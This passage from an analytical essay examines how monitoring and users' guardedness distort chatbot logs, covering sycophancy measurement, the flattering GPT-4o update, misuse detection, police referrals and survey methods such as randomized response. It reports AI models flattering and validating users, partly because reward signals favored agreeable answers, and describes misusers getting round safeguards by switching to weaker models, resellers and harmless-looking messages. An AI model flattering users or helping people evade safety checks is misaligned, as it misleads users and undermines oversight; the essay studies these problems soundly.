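The 20 million conversations that the publishers received came from people who had kept their chats. A user following the case closely might therefore have concluded in June 2025 that deleting a chat was pointless, and in January 2026 that deleting it was the best way to keep it from lawyers. If many people reasoned this way, deletions would have fallen after the first piece of news and risen after the second, and a study of only one of these changes could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

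## Sycophancy measured from logs

Researchers who look for sycophancy usually have nothing outside the log to compare an answer with, unlike the publishers' lawyers, who can search ChatGPT's answers for passages from articles they already have. These researchers therefore have a classifier judge the model's behavior, or use people's ratings and votes to see which answers people like. Guarded users could distort all of these measures, but nobody has measured by how much.

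### What classifiers look for

The simplest method is to count words. Washington Post journalists analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found that the chatbot told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no", Gizmodo reported. But "yes" is the right answer to many questions. The conversations also came from links that users had created to share, according to a passage quoted by beSpacific. People may prefer to share chats in which the chatbot agreed with them.

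A classifier that reads whole conversations can do better, but it needs a definition of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate how far a chatbot agreed with people on a scale from 1 to 9, and treated ratings above 5 as a sign of sycophancy. On that scale, a chatbot that agrees with someone who is right also looks sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a classifier that first judges whether the user's claim is valid, then flags agreement only if the claim needed correcting. Its labels matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples.

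This works for a claim about vaccines, but nobody can tell from a transcript who started a quarrel. Anthropic's classifier for personal guidance instead assesses how Claude responds to a one-sided story. Agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user counts as sycophancy because Claude has heard only one side. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic's staff checked some of the labels by hand, using conversations that users had allowed them to review. These users may write more openly than others, so the check can't show how accurate the classifier is on guarded chats.

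OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that sycophancy in a random sample of answers was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o model. OpenAI hasn't published the underlying rates, so readers can't tell whether sycophancy fell from, say, 10% of answers to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%. The comparison came from early A/B tests, in which different users get different models at the same time, so a news story about monitoring would have reached both groups and is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop might still have been larger or smaller in the chats that people kept out of ChatGPT altogether.

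### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published soon afterwards, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. It had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment,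 and because the update combined several changes, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, a small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. User approval is a poor check on sycophancy because flattery can raise it.

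*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of Claude, found a similar pattern. It searched 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could leave people with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgments and important decisions. Severe risk of false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of them. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of false beliefs, the most common cause was Claude's sycophantic agreement with what the user already thought. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those at moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The study could not measure how the same users would have rated a franker answer.

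Privacy concerns may also affect which chats get rated. On Claude, pressing either thumb shares the conversation with Anthropic, so someone who has just described an affair has a reason not to rate the chat. If many people avoid rating such chats, ratings will come disproportionately from conversations that users don't mind the company reading. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated chats may contain too many problematic conversations. Both biases could exist, since a chat can go badly without being embarrassing.

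### Votes between two answers

People can also show a taste for flattery when they choose between two answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied their classifier to three collections of such choices. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%. The gap between these shares was much larger, at 23.4 percentage points, when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the classifier labeled invalid.

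In Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five countries, the gap for the same kind of claim was −2.3 points, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference from Chatbot Arena may depend on who votes and what researchers ask them to judge. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may pick what they like, while annotators in a study of values may think harder about what a good answer should be. Social desirability bias could contribute, since choosing the franker answer makes an annotator look more sensible, but the two collections also contain different conversations, which could affect the gap.

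*ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M. The preferred answers had more emotional validation and more indirect language than the other answers, but the study found no difference in how the two treated the user's framing of the problem. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. The participants knew that researchers would see their choice, so some who enjoyed the flattery may have chosen a different chatbot to make a better impression.

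### What guarded users do to the rate

The overall rate of sycophancy depends on what people talk about as well as on the model. Suppose that 10% of chats are personal and that the model is sycophantic in 25% of those and in 5% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.10 × 25% + 0.90 × 5% = 7%

If half the personal chats vanish because people have become nervous about who reads them, 95 chats remain of every original 100. Five are personal, and the rate becomes

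(5 × 25% + 90 × 5%) / 95 ≈ 6.1%

The model has not changed, but a company that released a new version that month might think it had reduced sycophancy by an eighth. Anthropic's figures are slightly less sensitive to such a change. Relationships made up 12% of its guidance conversations. If half of those disappeared, the overall rate would fall from 9% to about 8%. This effect is also too small to explain the drop OpenAI reported for GPT-5. Even if every personal chat in the example disappeared, the rate would fall only from 7% to 5%, a decrease of 29%.

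Publishing a separate rate for each subject, as Anthropic does, makes a change in the mix visible, because the rate for personal chats stays at 25% no matter how many of them disappear. Separate rates don't help if people still write about personal matters but leave things out. If the classifier found sycophancy in only 15% of personal chats because people worded them guardedly, the overall rate would fall to 6%, and the model would appear franker about personal matters even in the separate rates.

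Leaving out personal details can change the model's answer as well as the classifier's label. The accountant who asks about a "friend" who drinks before work may get a blunt reply because the criticism isn't aimed at the user, whereas he might get reassurance if he asked about himself. Some evidence suggests that personal details encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages from invented users and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. People who hide who they are may therefore get less sycophantic answers, in which case the lower rate in the log would be accurate for the logged conversations but would not apply to people who confide in the model.

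Users who test the model can raise the measured rate of sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of discussions among ChatGPT users, describes people who tried to catch the chatbot flattering them. Some used material they already knew well, and one pretended to be a different person. If someone submits a deliberately bad poem and ChatGPT calls it brilliant, a classifier will correctly record sycophancy, even though the praise misled nobody. A log with many such tests would be a poor guide to how often people receive flattery they believe.

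Changes in users' candor may already have affected one trend in the rated Claude conversations. The share with a risk of distorted beliefs or decisions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift between subjects can't fully explain the increase. Signs that users were vulnerable became more common too. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether users had more troubles, whether they had become more comfortable disclosing them, or whether different people were rating conversations. New Claude models came out around the same time, so it is even harder to separate changes in users from changes in the model.

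### How users respond in the public datasets

If models give in when users push back, a dataset with more argumentative users will contain more sycophancy. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what users wrote after 489,283 answers in ShareChat, whose users shared their chats afterwards, and WildChat, whose users agreed to publication beforehand. They labeled a reply "checking" if it asked for evidence or confirmation, and "challenging" if it disputed the answer or offered a correction. Among replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 30.3% were checking or challenging in ShareChat, compared with 25.2% in WildChat. The gap was wider among all replies, at about 24% compared with 17%. ShareChat's conversations were also longer, averaging 6.9 exchanges compared with 3.3 in WildChat.

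Biswas and Lin did not measure sycophancy. But if other models respond to pushback as Claude does, the same model could look more sycophantic in ShareChat because users there argue more.

WildChat's users may have been more polite because they had agreed to publication, but the comparison can't show this because the samples also differed in other ways. The WildChat sample covered only American users of OpenAI's models, while the ShareChat sample covered English conversations from any country on four services. People may also be especially likely to share a chat in which they caught a mistake. Conversations full of checking and challenging were also more common when they began with a request for technical help (14.0%) than for writing (5.2%).

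One pattern reversed between the datasets. After answers that included a record of the model's reasoning, ShareChat users leaned toward disputing the answer, while WildChat users leaned toward asking for support. Studying one dataset alone could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about users in general.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, compared WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M. They counted praise as positive feedback, and corrections, rephrased requests and demands for missing information as negative. In the conversations they labeled by hand, 30 of 34 second messages from WildChat users contained feedback, compared with 43 of 74 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The LMSYS share was lower even though those conversations came from an earlier study that had picked out examples of feedback. Liu and colleagues note that people used WildChat for everyday tasks and the LMSYS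 site mainly to evaluate models. This difference may be one reason for the gap.

Praise was rare in both datasets and often did not reflect satisfaction with good advice. The messages that led to praised answers were slightly more toxic than a random sample. Many of the praised exchanges in LMSYS-Chat-1M were jailbreak attempts, in which users encouraged the model to continue with something harmful. In WildChat, the requests behind praised answers were clearer and more detailed than average. These comparisons are tentative because they relied on a classifier that had found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labeled conversations. Still, a researcher who used praise to detect flattery would be measuring different things in the two datasets.

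### Scripted tests

Researchers can avoid users' self-censorship by supplying the user's side of the conversation themselves, because a simulated user has no reason to worry about an employer or spouse reading it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, in which one model plays a user for 20 turns and another grades the chatbot's replies for sycophancy, pushback and other behavior. Every chatbot gets the same 30 starting prompts, on subjects such as mania and conspiracy theories.

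But the test's designers have to guess what people say when they confide in a chatbot. Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 3,298 messages, each meant to put a particular kind of pressure on the model, such as flattery or hostility. When two other models examined a sample of 210, both detected the intended pressure in 76% of the messages, but they agreed that it was the main one in only 23%. Long conversations are probably even harder to imitate. Moore and colleagues collected chats from people who said chatbots had harmed them. These conversations averaged about 82 messages, and 37.5% of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. That rate shows how sycophantic chatbots become in some real conversations, but it can't be compared with Anthropic's 9% because the sample was chosen for delusions.

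Companies also use logs to make their tests realistic. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on a fixed set of messages resembling those users send, and the main model's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, close to the drop in real traffic. This agreement suggests that the test represents the chats OpenAI can see. But if people avoid confessing certain things to ChatGPT, a test modeled on its traffic will probably lack those confessions too.

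In December 2025, Anthropic published results from invented and real conversations. When one model acted out troubling scenarios and another graded the replies, the Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also had the new models continue real conversations that earlier versions of Claude had started, and Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of them. The second test is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Some of the conversations may also have needed little correction, since Anthropic didn't select them for bad behavior by the old model. The gap between the two results therefore doesn't measure how unrealistic the invented users were. The real conversations were also subject to selection bias because they came from people who had pressed the feedback button.

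No published study appears to have varied whether people thought they were being observed and then measured sycophancy. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) varied whether a chatbot presented itself as a stranger or as familiar. People whose first session was about emotions were more comfortable with the stranger, but the study didn't measure whether the chatbot flattered them.

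Researchers could adapt the design of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) to test the effect of observation. Its 2,800 participants talked to a chatbot about a real dispute, and only the banner above the chat differed between groups. Some saw no banner, and others saw a reminder that the chatbot was not human or a warning about sycophancy. Researchers could instead show some participants a banner saying that staff might read the chat. They would also need a different chatbot, because the one in the study was instructed to treat every user's actions as justified, however much the user left out.

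## Misuse detection when users know they are monitored

Unlike researchers who measure sycophancy, a company looking for misuse often wants users to remember that someone might read their chats, because people who expect to be caught may not try. Misuse monitoring is therefore partly meant to change behavior. Detected misuse may fall because monitoring has deterred people, or because they have learned to hide misuse or taken it elsewhere.

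### How companies find misuse

Companies review what classifiers flag, ban users who break the rules, and also follow leads from outside their logs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that investigates tips from partners and public sources, tries to identify who is behind an account, and publishes its findings.

Tips are valuable because they don't depend on what a user typed. After a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, Anthropic found an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The user had told Claude to make the scripts sound like ordinary local journalism, so a classifier that assessed each script separately might have detected little wrong.

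That case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers hacking, scams, propaganda, weapons and other misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it has found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is also a set of case studies, mostly of scams and covert influence campaigns, so neither report lets readers calculate how common misuse is.

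Each company also sees only part of an operation. Anthropic can watch people plan a propaganda campaign and write its posts, but it can't follow the campaign once the posts are online. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian group that ran a fake research center in Latin America. The group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it produce campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that much of what the center published was apparently original research by local employees who didn't know they were working for Russians. People who write to a boss have reason to exaggerate their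 success, so even a complete log of these chats could give a false picture of the campaign.

### What the counts measure

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or potential damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

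Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase in the share of riskier accounts. Deterrence or displacement could also contribute if it mostly affected casual offenders. Suppose the first half of the year had 335 accounts at medium risk or higher and 665 at low risk. If the riskier group stayed the same size and the low-risk group shrank to 262, the riskier share would rise from 33.5% to 56.1% without anyone becoming more dangerous. But a 61% drop in the low-risk group seems too large for deterrence or displacement to explain the whole change, especially as Guru and colleagues report that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing. They also saw more users asking for help inside networks that those users had already broken into.

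The sample may favor less guarded users, because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail about the attacks to classify the techniques, and a careful attacker leaves less detail. The researchers also treat each account as one "actor", but Anthropic's later report describes a man in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and a reseller whose single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers.

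Counts of detections can rise for reasons unrelated to users' behavior. OpenAI sent 947 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Growth in users, new ways to upload files and better detection could all raise these numbers, so the counts cannot be used to tell whether monitoring deterred many offenders.

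### Less misuse, better hiding or a move elsewhere

Suppose 2,000 people a month misuse a chatbot and the company catches half of them. It then announces new monitoring, and the number it catches falls from 1,000 to 600. Perhaps 800 people stopped or switched to another service, which would look the same in the company's logs, and the company still catches half of the remaining 1,200. Or perhaps all 2,000 stayed but became so careful that the company now catches only 30%.

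The company would need other evidence to tell these apart. The table shows what it should find if only one explanation were true.

| Evidence | People gave up | People hid it better | People moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and attacks that victims report | Fall | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Misuse in chats the classifiers did not flag | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Outside tips that lead to the company's accounts | Fall | Stay the same | Fall |
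| Misuse on other services | Stays the same | Stays the same | Rises |

Reading unflagged chats is the most direct way to test whether users are hiding misuse, but misuse is rare. If one unflagged chat in 100,000 involves serious misuse, reviewers who read 10,000 at random will probably find none. A well-disguised request may also fool the reviewers. Tips avoid both problems, though a company can't control how many it gets.

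Without another company's data, victims' reports are the only evidence in the table that distinguishes giving up from moving elsewhere. But victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and crime rises and falls for many other reasons. Misuse on other services is also hard to measure, especially if people run models on their own computers. Some people will give up while others hide or move, so the evidence will rarely match a single column.

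Published threat reports are a poor source on deterrence because someone who decided not to try leaves no case to investigate. They do contain some evidence of hiding. Three Iranian propaganda groups disguised their location to get access to Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in Iran, but then repeatedly named their cities, institutions and jobs in their chats. They were evidently much less worried about Anthropic reading their chats than about it blocking their access. However, Anthropic used those details to identify them, so more discreet groups are less likely to appear in its report.

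### Where attackers go

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, said it had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the attacks' greater speed and scale and their lower cost largely to the spread of automated hacking tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." Attackers can download open models and run them themselves, while the resellers sell unauthorized access to commercial models.

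This information comes from organizations that were attacked, so it doesn't depend on what an AI company could see. The increase is evidence that monitoring by the big companies has not stopped AI-assisted attacks overall. But it doesn't show that monitoring drove attackers to these alternatives. Attackers may have chosen the alternatives for their price, and some may never have used ChatGPT or Claude.

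Anthropic's cases give better evidence of motive. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect answers from Claude Fable to train their own models in hacking. When Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, they switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. A service for life scientists sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A researcher working on a dangerous form of bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models because the company's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones.

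All of these users were reacting to blocked requests, and would have had the same reason to switch if they had been certain nobody could read their chats. Researchers looking for displacement caused by observation would need to find people who left a model that was still helping them. Researchers can't identify these people from a log, because they look like any other customer who stopped visiting.

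People also use several models because each does something different. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding groups that did this. One was a propaganda operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after an earlier disruption. It used ChatGPT to write instructions that it apparently gave to other models to make videos.

A user who switches to another AI company may still appear in the first company's logs. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic thinks was linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage and asked whether the person in it was behaving abnormally. These customers didn't know that Anthropic was involved, so they could not have adjusted their behavior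 to its monitoring. But their chats are an imperfect sample of unobserved behavior, because they knew that Moonshot could read what they typed, and they may differ from Claude's own customers in many ways.

### Traffic that leaves no log

Some business customers buy access under zero data retention agreements. Lightcap states that OpenAI never logs what these customers send or what its models answer. Law firms and hospitals have lawful reasons to want this. But investigators who later learn of a crime have no conversations to search, and researchers can't include this traffic in estimates of how common misuse is.

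A company can screen a request without keeping it, because a classifier can read the text, block the request if necessary and discard the text. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic blocks prohibited hacking requests to its most capable models as they arrive, though they don't discuss zero data retention. Lightcap does not mention live screening in the statement.

The service for life scientists is a partial test. It reached Claude through a zero-retention channel, which hid the content from Anthropic's investigators. Its developers still worried that Claude's safety classifiers would block their customers, which suggests that live screening continued. Anthropic discovered the service in May 2026 after blocking a request that would normally have gone through the service, and learned more from the developers' use of Claude on other accounts. It banned all the accounts it could connect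 to the service, but the operator returned within days, and the service's customers continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

Live screening works best when a single request is plainly dangerous, and is much weaker against a scheme whose individual messages look harmless. Anthropic describes a company that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and at least 25,000 users talked to them over two weeks. The company's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and the fraud was not visible in any one exchange. To detect such a scheme, investigators need to compare many conversations, or at least records of who sent messages and when.

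Anthropic argues that safe access to powerful biology tools requires checking who users are and retaining some data. The cases support this for a small group of high-risk uses but don't show that a company should store everyone's chats. Keeping more chats would also give ordinary users another reason to hold back.

Privately run models leave a larger gap, since no company can screen or store the requests people send them. One China-based user who was building software to plan attacks on air defenses ran such a model alongside Claude, so Anthropic could see only part of the project. Usage studies have a different gap when they exclude banned accounts, as Chatterji and colleagues did. Threat reports and usage studies therefore cover different people, so researchers can't calculate a misuse rate by dividing the cases in one by the conversations in the other.

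### When a company calls the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account and that staff had then reviewed and banned it. They did not tell the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized for not telling the police.

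By the time of the letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user planning violence may not mention the target, the means or the timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. The company found a second account belonging to the killer only after the police released the killer's name. The letter does not say when that account was opened, so it isn't clear whether the ban led the killer to use it.

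When a company bans a person, it can no longer see what that person is thinking. If the person comes back unrecognized, reviewers will judge the new chats without seeing the old ones. This is a reason to refer some people to the police when banning them, since the police can follow up outside the chatbot.

These referrals are separate from government requests for user data. OpenAI received 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to its transparency page. Neither figure measures how often OpenAI contacted the police on its own initiative. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which gives users little idea of what would lead it to do so.

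More flexible criteria should catch more people who leave out their plans, but they will also catch more people who have no plans. Suppose the accountant types, after a humiliating meeting, that he could kill his boss. A reviewer who requires a target, a weapon and a date will probably take no action. A reviewer who allows for missing details has to decide whether the accountant is venting or dangerous. If the accountant has read about Tumbler Ridge, he may not type the sentence at all, and then the chatbot can't calm him down or suggest where to get help.

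O'Leary's letter does not estimate how many people react this way. The closest measurements come from other settings, such as Penney's finding that people read Wikipedia's terrorism articles less after the Snowden leaks. Even a weak reaction could affect many people. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If news of police referrals led 1% of them to stay silent, 12,000 people a week would miss the helplines that ChatGPT is supposed to recommend. The 1% is a made-up figure for illustration, and the true share could be close to zero.

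Security researchers face a related problem, because their questions can look like an attacker's. Anthropic has a verification program that lets defenders keep using its models for riskier requests of this kind. This should reassure professionals who can prove what they do, but students and hobbyists who don't want to register may stop asking, and the drop in questions would look like a drop in attempted hacking. Comparing verified researchers with similar people who chose not to register wouldn't show how many stayed away out of fear, since some would have found the form too much trouble.

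### Whether to tell users

Monitoring can deter only people who know or suspect that it exists. Users also can't meaningfully consent to monitoring unless they are told about it, and many have never heard that staff read chats. If they know that reviewers may see a conversation, they can decide what to risk saying. Users who learn about monitoring from a scandal may greatly overestimate how many people are reading.

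The argument against disclosure is that it makes users less candid, which can deprive reviewers of evidence. A person planning an attack may leave out the details reviewers need, while someone with violent thoughts but no plan may stop asking for help. That would harm the second person even if disclosure deterred the first. But secrecy doesn't keep users candid for long. Millions of people learned about review and referral from news about Project Lily and Tumbler Ridge, which gave little detail on when either happens.

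A company can explain who reviews chats, how long it keeps them and what might lead it to call the police without revealing how its classifiers work. That would support informed consent and achieve most of the intended deterrence, and it could reassure people whose conversations don't come close to the threshold for referral. OpenAI's more flexible criteria make this harder. The more a referral depends on a reviewer's judgment, the less the company can tell a user in advance what will happen if they type a particular sentence.

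## Estimating and reducing the distortion

Researchers who study a company's logs need to know how much those logs differ from what people would write unobserved, whatever the company tells its users about monitoring. They can calculate how wrong a measured share of conversations could be without any new information about users, but the range is often too wide to be useful. To narrow it, they need either an assumption about the missing conversations or more evidence, such as a survey or an experiment.

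### Bounds on the true share

Suppose a sample is missing 20% of people's conversations, and 1.9% of the conversations it includes are emotional. The 1.9% matches the share of messages that Chatterji and colleagues put under relationships and personal reflection, but the 20% is invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real figure. The true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% (0.80 × 1.9%), if none of the missing conversations are emotional, to about 21.5% (1.5% + 20%), if all of them are.

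The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of calculation for missing data in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that economists call the results worst-case bounds because they rest on no assumptions about the missing cases and therefore give the widest range that fits the data. The range is always as wide as the missing share, here 20 percentage points, and a larger sample does not narrow it. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had used the idea for surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the results were often so conservative.

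At the other extreme, researchers can assume that the missing conversations are just like the rest, which gives a single answer of 1.9% but is hard to believe. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes a "vast middle ground" between the two. For example, researchers might assume that missing conversations are at most three times as likely to be emotional as observed ones. The upper limit is then

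0.80 × 1.9% + 0.20 × 5.7% ≈ 2.7%

The table gives the upper limit for other assumptions, again with 1.9% of the observed conversations being emotional.

| Share of conversations missing | Missing ones at most 3 times as likely to be emotional | At most 10 times as likely | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 21.5% |
| 40% | 3.4% | 8.7% | 41.1% |

Researchers can also calculate how different the missing conversations would have to be to change a conclusion. With 20% of conversations missing, the true share of emotional conversations could reach 5% only if about 17% of the missing ones were emotional, nine times the observed rate. Someone who finds that implausible can still accept that emotional use is fairly rare.

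Knowing why conversations are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applied this idea to HIV tests in Malawi, where some results were missing for reasons unrelated to HIV status, namely careless data collection and people moving away. Suppose that a storage fault erased 15% of all chats regardless of subject, and users deleted another 5%. Only the deleted chats could then differ from the rest, and the range shrinks to between 1.8% and 7.7%. This works only if the cause is unrelated to the subject. Excluding business accounts wouldn't meet that condition, because people write about different things at work.

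These calculations assume that the classifier labels the observed conversations correctly, so they don't account for guarded wording. They also require a figure for the missing share. A company can count deleted chats, but nobody can count the questions people decided not to type, so researchers can only try several values for those, as in the table.

### Why weighting fails

Survey researchers usually correct for people missing from a sample by weighting. If young people are underrepresented, each young respondent counts for more. This works when, among people of the same age, whether someone is missing is unrelated to what the survey measures.

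Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of conversations from younger and older users, and that 4% of the younger group's and 2% of the older group's are emotional, so the true share is 3%. If younger users delete 40% of their conversations and older users delete 10%, regardless of subject, the emotional share in the log falls to 2.8%. Weighting the two groups equally restores the 3%.

Now suppose both groups delete half of their emotional chats and a tenth of the rest. The log shows 2.3% for younger users and 1.1% for older ones, and weighting them equally gives 1.7%. Weighting can't correct for the deletions because, within each age group, the remaining chats differ from the deleted ones. Adding more traits, such as country or sex, helps only if people with the same traits delete emotional and other chats equally often.

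Researchers also can't estimate the right weights from the log. They would need to know how likely an emotional chat is to survive, and *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that such a probability generally can't be learned from the surviving data alone. Survey designers have the same problem when people choose not to answer. They mostly use weights anyway, though *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) calls the underlying assumption implausible for voluntary surveys.

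### Randomized response

Researchers could ask users what they deleted or held back, but people may not admit it. *Randomized Response*, a 1965 paper by the statistician Stanley Warner, proposed a way to ask without learning what any individual did. Each person gets a spinner that points to A with a known probability and to B the rest of the time. For a chatbot survey, A could stand for "I have deleted a chat because someone might read it" and B for "I have not." The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether the statement it points to is true. The interviewer can't tell whether a "yes" came from someone who deleted a chat or someone who didn't.

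If π is the share of people who have deleted a chat for this reason, the expected share of "yes" answers is

P(yes) = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Solving for π gives

π = (P(yes) − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Suppose the spinner points to A three quarters of the time and 400 of 1,000 users say "yes." The estimated share of users who have deleted a chat is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.50, or 30%. As a check, 300 users who had deleted a chat would give 225 "yes" answers and the other 700 would give 175, for a total of 400.

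The randomness that protects people also makes the estimate less precise. Its margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly, and matching that precision would take about 4,600 people instead of 1,000. Moving p closer to one half protects people more but makes the estimate worse, and at exactly one half the answers contain no information about π.

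Randomized response is worth the loss of precision only if many people would lie when asked directly. Warner compared it with direct questioning by mean squared error, which combines bias with random error, for a survey of 1,000 people in which 60% belong to a sensitive group and p is 0.7. If 30% of that group would deny membership when asked directly, the error of randomized response is about a twentieth that of direct questioning. If only 5% would, its error is 36% larger. Both results assume that everyone answers truthfully when using the spinner.

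The same survey could ask whether people had decided not to ask a chatbot something because someone might read it, a decision that logs don't record. This would measure the share of people rather than conversations, so to use it in the formula for measured prevalence, researchers would also need to know how many conversations each person withheld and on what subjects. Each additional sensitive question would need its own randomization.

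Rare behavior is especially hard to measure this way. If 2% of users had withheld a question about suicide, a survey of 1,000 people with p at three quarters would have a margin of error above 5 percentage points. If a tenth of respondents distrusted the spinner and always said "no," the estimate would be about −3%.

### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. Researchers randomly divide users into two groups and ask how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I have asked a chatbot for a recipe." The other group sees the same three plus "I have deleted a chat because someone might read it." If the first group averages 1.60 and the second 1.75, the difference suggests that 15% of users have deleted a chat for that reason.

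This also reduces precision, because the harmless statements add variation. With 500 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error would be about 11 points, so the 15% could be anywhere from 4% to 26%. The method also assumes that people count truthfully and that adding the fourth statement doesn't change their answers to the other three. A count of four reveals that the fourth statement is true of that person, so researchers choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

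### How indirect questions perform

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that compared people's answers with records of what they did. Direct questions produced inaccurate answers on some subjects. In one study of Ugandan businesses, 85% of the tax evaders denied evading taxes. But indirect questions were often no more accurate, and were sometimes less accurate.

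List experiments usually produce more admissions than direct questions. Some of the extra admissions may be mistakes, although researchers have often taken them as proof that the method works. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments against individual records, and the method reduced accuracy in both. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 18% of the reports of tax evasion were false with a list experiment, compared with 5% with a direct question. In a study of voter turnout, people seem to have given a number that sounded reasonable without really counting.

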